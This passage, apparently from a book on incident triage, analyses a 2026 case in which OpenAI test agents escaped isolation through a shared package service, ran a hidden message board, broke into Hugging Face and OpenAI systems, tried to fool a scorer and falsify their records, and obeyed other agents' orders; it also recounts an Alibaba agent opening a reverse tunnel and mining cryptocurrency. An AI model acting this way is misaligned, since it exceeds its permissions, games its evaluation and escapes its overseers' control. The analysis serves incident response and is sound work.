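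The book's most ambitious proposal is an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer an incident's cause and choose the smallest containment step that works. In one scenario, it finishes responding before any person intervenes. That could be worthwhile when the response is to switch off a single faulty data source, which staff can easily switch back on. Letting an AI decide whether there is an adversary is riskier, as METR's experience with AI analysts at OpenAI suggests.

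### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

An operator investigating itself has reasons to prefer some causes to others, which is the main argument for bringing in outsiders. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

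OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' unsanctioned message boards in May and their compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions in advance, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test's design had contributed. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had responded.

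METR had publicly set out what a full investigation would need, as The Decoder reported. The inquiry fell well short of it.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, but not of the research model that powered about 95% |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the environments | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
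| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days over three visits |

METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. As a safeguard, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and it reported that OpenAI had not. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

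METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave outside investigators access while its own investigation was still under way, showed them transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators learned only on that visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was part of an agent's name.

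Critics object that the inquiry was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could cut the text, and it can decline to invite the same people after the next incident. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Some critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has the legal power to investigate accidents without the company's permission.

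The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the agents under investigation ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expect that errors remain.

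Both views can be right about different parts of the case. The published report is strong evidence of what the agents did in those weeks and whether anyone had told them to do it, which is much of what triage needs. It does not cover whether OpenAI trained the model badly or responded too slowly, so nobody should treat it as clearing the company of either. An operator planning its own outside review could improve on these terms by letting the investigators choose the dates and test the model.

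### Legal duties that depend on the cause

Reporting deadlines often arrive before investigators have finished. Some laws ask about the cause directly, while others use it to define which incidents count.

The EU's NIS2 directive has the most direct reporting rule on the cause of an incident. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing, and member states had to apply it through national law from October 2024. A covered organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, indicating, where applicable, whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A malfunctioning AI system can therefore trigger the duty as easily as an intruder can. If the organisation suspects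 a crime, the authority that receives the warning must also advise it on reporting the incident to the police.

California's SB 53 builds causes into its definitions. It has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that merely uses someone else's assistant is outside it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

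- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or removal, leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
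- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

Stolen weights suggest an attack, help with a weapon suggests misuse, and loss of control would usually be a spontaneous failure. The deception category needs the most care because it is the only one that does not require injury or damage. A team that wrongly blames an intruder for a disabled monitor may never ask whether the model deceived its developer. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit such deception, and a test of hacking ability may not qualify.

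New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting rules for critical safety incidents, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), require the same information as California's but give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. The client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* cites that difference as part of what makes New York's standard distinct. New York defines "critical safety incident" elsewhere in its statute, so a developer should check the facts against both states' definitions. California's reporting period runs from discovery of the incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay New York's deadline by putting off its conclusion.

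Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report depends on whether the AI system directly or indirectly caused the harm, not on whether anyone intended it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Investigators can avoid altering the original system by replaying the incident on a copy.

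The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offered draft documents to help providers prepare. In July 2026, the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers can check the amended text to see which date governs their incident reports.

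For general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists separate deadlines. The cause can shorten these, since a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days and serious harm to health within 15.

| Rules | First report due | Shorter deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | None | A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report within a month of that notification |
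| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer may amend its report |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer may amend its report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware, at the latest | 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report may follow an incomplete one |
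| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

If two possible causes of an incident have different reporting deadlines, the operator should meet the earlier one. A leak of customer records may also trigger duties under data protection law, whatever the cause.

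### Reporting a cause that is still unknown

None of these laws requires certainty in the first report. Under NIS2, the organisation reports what it suspects, and even the final report need only give the type of threat or root cause that likely triggered the incident. Suppose the office assistant belongs to an electricity supplier, the leak counts as significant, and the probability of an outside adversary in the provisional call is still 0.67. The early warning should say that the company suspects a malicious act. That probability was too low for a public accusation, but authorities expect early warnings to change, and under NIS2 notifying does not in itself increase the organisation's liability.

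The three reports might describe the cause as follows. In this invented version, the first suspicion turns out to be wrong.

| Report | What the company writes about the cause |
|---|---|
| Early warning | We suspect a malicious act but have not confirmed one. A supplier's document contained an instruction to forward customer records. We do not know who wrote it or why. A fault in our mail tool probably contributed |
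| 72-hour notification | In replays, the document made the leak much more likely. We have found no unfamiliar logins in the past 30 days of records. We are waiting for the supplier to identify the author |
| Final report | We withdraw our suspicion of a malicious act. The supplier has shown that an employee wrote the sentence for human readers. The assistant took it as a command, and our mail tool accepted an outside recipient |

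In the 72-hour notification, the company states which records it checked, because "no evidence of an attack" would be true even if nobody had looked. For the same reason, an operator should not select "malfunction" on a form just because it has found no intruder. If the form has no option for an undetermined cause, the operator can choose the closest option and explain the doubt in the free-text field.

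A correction should identify the statement it replaces, give the new evidence and explain what recipients should now do differently. It should go to everyone who received the earlier statement, including the police and any customers or suppliers the operator warned. If the cause turns out to be a fault in the operator's assistant and not an intruder, a customer that changed every password can stop looking for an intruder, but may still need to check its own assistant for the same fault.

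The operator should keep the original report, with its date, unchanged. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A dated record of the provisional judgement helps to show both. If an incident is still ongoing when NIS2's final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within one month of handling the incident.

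## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, call by call

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had launched as part of a test broke into Hugging Face's servers. For another week, neither company knew that the agents came from this test. During that time, staff at both companies had to decide several times what they were dealing with, using partial evidence.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises in which a model has to reach a hidden "flag" through a specified weakness in the target software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's research network. The agents used this shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

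The table compares what the agents did with what people knew at the time. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew and decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | In earlier training runs, left each other messages on the package service and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | OpenAI did not find out until 5 July |
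| 27 June | Scanned the research network | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, built a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
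| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 13–18 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
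| 20–21 July | Lost their access as OpenAI shut the tests down | The companies linked their investigations, and OpenAI told the public the next day |

### 27 June: an alert from a known test

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff that something was scanning the research network. The scan could have come from an intruder looking for a way in, a hacking test working as intended, or test agents going beyond their exercise. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI later reported that the run's agents had been using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network.

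The responders had correctly identified the source, but they mistakenly treated "it's one of our tests" as if it also meant "it's allowed". The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so messages between them meant that a barrier had failed, whatever the messages contained. That was reason enough to pause the run, save its records and find out how far the agents had got. Pausing would have delayed the research somewhat, but on the illustrative figures given earlier for a research run, it is worthwhile if the chance of a real incident is above about 2%.

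The advice is more understandable given that scanning is ordinary behaviour in a hacking exercise. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta and considers this kind of testing totally normal. Staff who regularly see such alerts will tend to stop investigating once they find the test behind an alert, but they also need to check whether the test permits the activity.

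### 5 to 7 July: a compromise, a rebuild and a restart

The package service failed late on 4 July under the agents' traffic. The next day, staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account with lasting access, as well as changes that required administrator rights. A dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen key could have left similar traces. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the investigation showed that agents had compromised the service.

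OpenAI was right to begin by taking the service offline and preserving its storage before rebuilding it. Its decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July is harder to defend. The team had blocked the flaw that gave the agents administrator access and reported it to the service's maker. But the agents had found this previously unknown flaw themselves, and nothing suggested that they would stop looking for others. The team had in effect classified the event as a software vulnerability, which was only part of the cause.

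According to METR, OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet.

It would have been better for OpenAI to keep the hacking tests paused until someone had read the agents' reasoning from between 26 June and 4 July. If the work could not wait, OpenAI could have restarted with a few agents, no shared package service and live monitoring. It already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests.

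The leaders in charge on 5 July also lacked information that colleagues had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission in late May. The 27 June responders had also found the message board. But the leaders handling the July compromise were unaware of the board and its significance, and the rebuild erased the messages from the live service. If the earlier observations had been in one running record, the leaders would have recognised the compromise as the third sign in six weeks that agents were getting around their limits, and repairing one piece of software would have looked inadequate.

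OpenAI now accepts part of this criticism. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

### 11 to 13 July: an intruder at Hugging Face

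Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion, but accounts differ on when. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dated the detection to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that staff ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July.

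The responders saw an intruder that stole credentials, moved between groups of servers and worked far faster than a person could. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparations, and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. The obvious explanation was a criminal or state group using AI agents, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported the year before. The same behaviour would also have fitted a researcher's experiment that had got out of control, or an agent that nobody had told to attack.

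Hugging Face did not have to choose between these explanations to contain the intrusion. It closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, which would have been right whichever explanation was correct. It's hard to suggest a better first call. The company implied only one weakness, its weekend cover, by later changing its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

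### Forensic models that refused to help

The investigators next had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They wanted AI models to help reconstruct the sequence, and first tried leading commercial models through their makers' online services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

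The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the working credentials in it, inside the company.

METR's investigators had the same problem while working inside OpenAI. Safeguards against hacking interfered when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts, until OpenAI gave them a version without those safeguards. They described that access as crucial to their work.

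The safeguards worked as intended, in a sense, because they detect text that resembles an attack, and an accurate record of an attack resembles one. The model's provider faces its own triage problem, because a responder's request can look like misuse and the evidence that it isn't lies outside the conversation. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work.

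An operator can apply for that kind of access in advance or keep a capable open-weight model ready. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that response teams test the model they plan to use on real malicious material before an incident. A test on harmless sample logs would not have revealed this problem.

### 16 and 17 July: a disclosure and a customer's question

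On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered the agents and did not name a culprit. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's provisional public call was careful about most things. The company reported what it had observed, said which damage it had ruled out and told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It was less careful about the possible origins, writing that the model might be a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both possibilities suggest a person who had deliberately obtained a model without limits. Hugging Face did not mention the true explanation, a developer's own test with the safeguards turned down. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) accordingly presented the case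 as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

Two clues pointed elsewhere. Hugging Face noted that the agents seemed to run on software built for security research. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. Neither clue was strong, since criminals also use research tools and may want hacking datasets. Together they justified adding an escaped test to the list of possible causes and privately asking the few companies with models this capable whether they were running a test.

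OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Security Affairs' summary of Reuters' reporting dates the companies' first conversation about the breach to about 20 July. The two accounts may differ only over whether the customer enquiry counts as that first conversation.

By then, OpenAI's security staff knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. They now read that unidentified agents, apparently running on security research software, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI datasets. These two facts justified searching OpenAI's network records for traffic to Hugging Face, though they didn't prove a connection. Any developer running such tests had reason to do the same that day, but Anthropic reviewed its own only after OpenAI's disclosure.

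### 19 July: five and a half hours

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the package service. Agents had caused both earlier alerts involving the same service, on 27 June and 5 July, so they should have been treated as the most likely cause from the start, although an outsider with stolen keys could also have caused the requests.

Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents did much of that day's damage:

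- At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage for them.
- At 15:59 they took full control of one of the machines underneath the package service.
- At 16:48 they created a new administrator account.

OpenAI's later rule for the most severe alerts requires a pause within half an hour of the alert, which would have come before all of these. But the rule might not have been enough, because the first alert identified a set of accounts and not a test, so staff could not have known at once which runs to pause. They could have cut off the package service, which had already been compromised once that month, without knowing more about the cause. This would have interrupted other research but would probably have been worth it.

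### 20 July: two investigations become one

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The responders also examined files from an account on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found the account's credentials exposed online and used the account to store stolen material. The files, which OpenAI had preserved before removing them from public view, included credentials for Hugging Face.

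OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have these replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the case is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for a routine precaution.

The matching credentials were strong grounds for suspecting that the two incidents were the same, but they did not prove it. Keys can leak, and two unconnected intruders can pick up the same one. OpenAI concluded only that the incidents might be the same. Hugging Face then supplied two further matches, as its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to leave all of these traces. The evidence was also more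 reliable because it came from two organisations' records.

If Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's service when OpenAI called on 17 July, asking about it could have connected the investigations three days earlier, before the agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. Victims are often reluctant, with good reason, to share technical traces with a customer while the intruder is unknown, but they can still ask the owner of a name or address in their logs to explain it.

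### How many agents took part, and what they wanted

In its first public explanation, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had broken into Hugging Face to cheat by obtaining the test's solutions.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that the event was larger than it had first appeared. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

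Most of these agents did not need the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR and Redwood, quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), say that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making their flags look legitimate, including a project to falsify their own records.

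The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence about motive is less precise than the evidence about scale. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models found that 97 agents considered information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 considered searching for solutions or other agents' records. Asked to pick one main motive per agent, the models picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they considered the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than wrong.

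On either account, nobody outside the test was involved, so the triage call is the same, but the repair differs. If the agents had only been seeking answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping solutions out of their reach. Because they also acted on a false belief about grading, OpenAI needed to consider what its models learn about how they are scored and what they do when an honest solution seems impossible.

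Impossible exercises were probably a large part of the cause. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these unsolved exercises made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

### The final classification

Software entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This was an intrusion but not an attack in the sense used here, because no adversary intended the harm. Hugging Face still lost little by treating it as an attack, since it had to replace the stolen credentials regardless of who held them. The true cause mattered more afterwards, when OpenAI could add its own records to Hugging Face's reconstruction of the event and there was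 no criminal gang for the police to find.

For OpenAI, the intrusion was a spontaneous failure to which several design flaws contributed. The company had given the agents impossible exercises, shared credentials and a package service that could reach the internet, and had left its best monitors off. The models' tendencies mattered too. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and that training had rewarded some of this probing. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that the set-up and the model both contributed.

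The conclusion that no human directed the agents has support beyond OpenAI's own statements. METR reported that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness in its target, and that later orders came from other agents on the message board. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so the public has to rely on METR's description. SANS Internet Storm Center's early commentary advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR's findings provide much of that corroboration, although the investigators worked from records that OpenAI supplied.

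A responder could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from these messages. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had not authorised this. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had permission. Approvals like this were good evidence of human direction in the espionage campaign, but at OpenAI they came from other agents. A responder who finds an order or approval therefore has to trace it to the account that sent it before concluding that a person was in charge.

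OpenAI has acknowledged that such behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", as its own early calls illustrate. To a security team, the scan on 27 June came from an authorised test, and the compromise on 5 July came from a flaw the team could block. To people who study model behaviour, the notes one agent left for another in May could have seemed a curiosity. The danger was clearer to anyone who saw all three events, and OpenAI has since changed who must respond to such signs.

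### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Much of the press coverage used a simpler category, "rogue". The word appeared in the headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and in headlines from other outlets. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it, telling Stokel-Walker that the system had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

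Both men spoke the day after OpenAI's first disclosure. METR's later findings fit Hobbhahn's version better. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason, so it is inaccurate to say the agents merely did what OpenAI had asked. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none did.

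The findings do not show a plan against people. Most of the activity was aimed at passing a test. But "hyperfocused" does not quite describe it, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One reason to avoid "rogue" in an incident record is that it directs attention to the model alone. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said the test appeared to have been neither well isolated nor well monitored, and both were OpenAI's responsibility. A responder would do better to write that the agents acted outside their instructions and that no person directed them, because colleagues can check both statements against the records.

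## What a wrong first call does

On 27 June OpenAI's responders let a test continue after an alert, which left its agents free to take further action. Wrong first calls often do harm indirectly like this, because responders leave the real cause running, save the wrong records and call in people who look in the wrong place. The damage depends on both the real cause and the one the team mistook it for.

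| Error | Containment | Evidence | Who investigates | Fact that should expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous failure taken for an attack | Staff change passwords and block addresses while the faulty system keeps running | They save login and network records but may lose prompts, reasoning traces and model versions | Security staff and perhaps police, who look for a person | The behaviour returns after staff have shut out the supposed intruder, at times that match the system's own actions |
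| Attack taken for a malfunction | Staff repair and restart the system while the intruder keeps access | The repair wipes memory, and old access logs expire | Engineers or the vendor, who ask whether the part works | Nobody can find the fault, or other machines fail in the same way |
| Design flaw taken for misuse | The operator closes one account, and everyone else keeps using the same design | Staff keep the user's messages but don't test the design | The abuse team and lawyers | Unconnected users run into the same behaviour |
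| Misuse taken for a design flaw | Engineers adjust the product while the user carries on, perhaps through other accounts | Staff study one conversation and never link the accounts | Product engineers | The same few users are behind the behaviour after every fix |

A team can copy the entry in the last column into its provisional call, as one of the facts that would reverse it.

### An agent that looked like an intruder

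Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran into a version of the first error while training ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that presents ROME, reports that a firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first treated the alerts as a "conventional security incident". The paper's examples of such an incident are an outside compromise and misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic, so the case is only partly one of mistaking a failure for an attack. Neither explanation involved the agent, but both were reasonable. Criminals often take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the team had no obvious reason to suspect a model that was supposed to be practising programming tasks.

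The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside machine get past a firewall. It had also used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. None of the task prompts had asked for either action.

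If the team had kept to its first call, it would probably have replaced credentials and tightened the firewall. Those steps might have blocked some of the traffic, but the next training run could have produced the same behaviour by another route. The firewall log alone couldn't identify the agent, so the team also needed the training records, which a security analyst looking for an intruder might not think to save.

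The corrected call led to a different repair. The researchers reviewed the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into problems of security, controllability and trustworthiness. They then built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job where changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and added example runs in which the agent avoids the hazard.

Matching timestamps are strong evidence that the agent carried out the actions, but weaker evidence that nobody influenced it. An adversary could have planted an instruction in a software package or web page that the agent read during training, and the task prompt would still have looked innocent. It would also have helped to check who controlled the address at the other end of the tunnel and whose wallet the mining would have paid, but the paper's account of the incident includes neither detail.

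### The Illinois water pump

Investigators published an account of how a false alarm arose at a small American water utility, though the case did not involve AI. On 8 November 2011 the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois, asked a computer repairman to look into a failed pump. He found that in June someone had logged in to the control system from a Russian IP address. The username of a contractor who had helped set up the system appeared beside the address.

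The utility passed this on to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it reached a state intelligence centre, which issued a report on 10 November titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, whoever wrote it assumed that a hacker had stolen the contractor's password. The report stated that the intruder had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. Someone leaked the report, and the story set off what the Associated Press (2011) called a minor panic.

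The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, had been on holiday in Russia in June when the utility phoned and asked him to check some data. He logged in, looked at the charts and changed nothing. Nobody at the intelligence centre called him before issuing the report, although his name was in the log.

A second team corrected the error. ICS-CERT, which handled incidents in industrial control systems for the US government at the time, learned of the intelligence report on 16 November and found nothing in an initial log file to support it (*Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, 2011). With the FBI, it then sent people to the site to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. On 23 November, 13 days after the original report, it announced that neither agency had found any evidence of an intrusion.

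The wrong call did little physical harm, since no customer lost water, but it took attention away from the pump. Two weeks after the repairman's visit, ICS-CERT was still analysing why the pump had failed. Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical fault. He had an interest in clearing the system he had helped to install, but the official finding supports him on the main point.

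The attack theory also changed how people interpreted other facts. Operators had noticed glitches in the remote access system for two or three months, and the intelligence report linked these to the supposed intrusion. Mimlitz blamed an old computer and another contractor's changes to the network. The five months between the login and the failure should have raised doubts, because such a long gap makes coincidence more likely, even though an intruder can wait that long. A phone call would have settled who had logged in.

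### An attack that engineers treated as a breakdown

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, may have made the opposite mistake with an AI system. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had planted code and altered settings, then sat in meetings about the damage "pretending to be clueless". If the posts are accurate, his colleagues were looking for a fault while he heard their theories and could have removed evidence before they reached it.

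ByteDance confirmed the sabotage but not the story about the meetings, and it called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). The case shows that an insider can sabotage training, but there is only hearsay evidence that anyone first mistook the sabotage for a malfunction.

A better documented case comes from industrial security. On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. Such controllers stop a process automatically when they detect dangerous conditions, but everything in the plant seemed normal. Hackers had interfered with the controller, and investigators later found malware, now known as Triton, built to take over this kind of controller.

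Julian Gutmanis, who investigated a second shutdown that August, said the June inquiry had covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. The plant went back into operation. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that the attackers affected six controllers in August, compared with one in June. Each outage lasted about a week. At worst, the attacks could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

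The first call affected all three parts of the response. It delayed containment, so the attackers had two more months in the network and ran their programs several times. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) adds that the controller's maker, Schneider Electric, advised the plant to move the system to a more secure network design. Gutmanis thought this was good advice for a new plant but risky during an incident, because it could expose administrators' passwords to a machine that the attackers still controlled.

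The two sides disagree about the evidence. Schneider says the plant removed the controller's main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California, and that no Schneider staff were on site. Cutting the power had cleared the memory, so the laboratory could not tell whether anyone had tampered with it. If so, the plant destroyed the best evidence before any specialist could examine it, much as an operator does by killing an agent's process before saving its context. But E&E News, drawing on interviews and unpublished documents, reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant before taking the controller away, which would have given someone a chance to copy the memory first.

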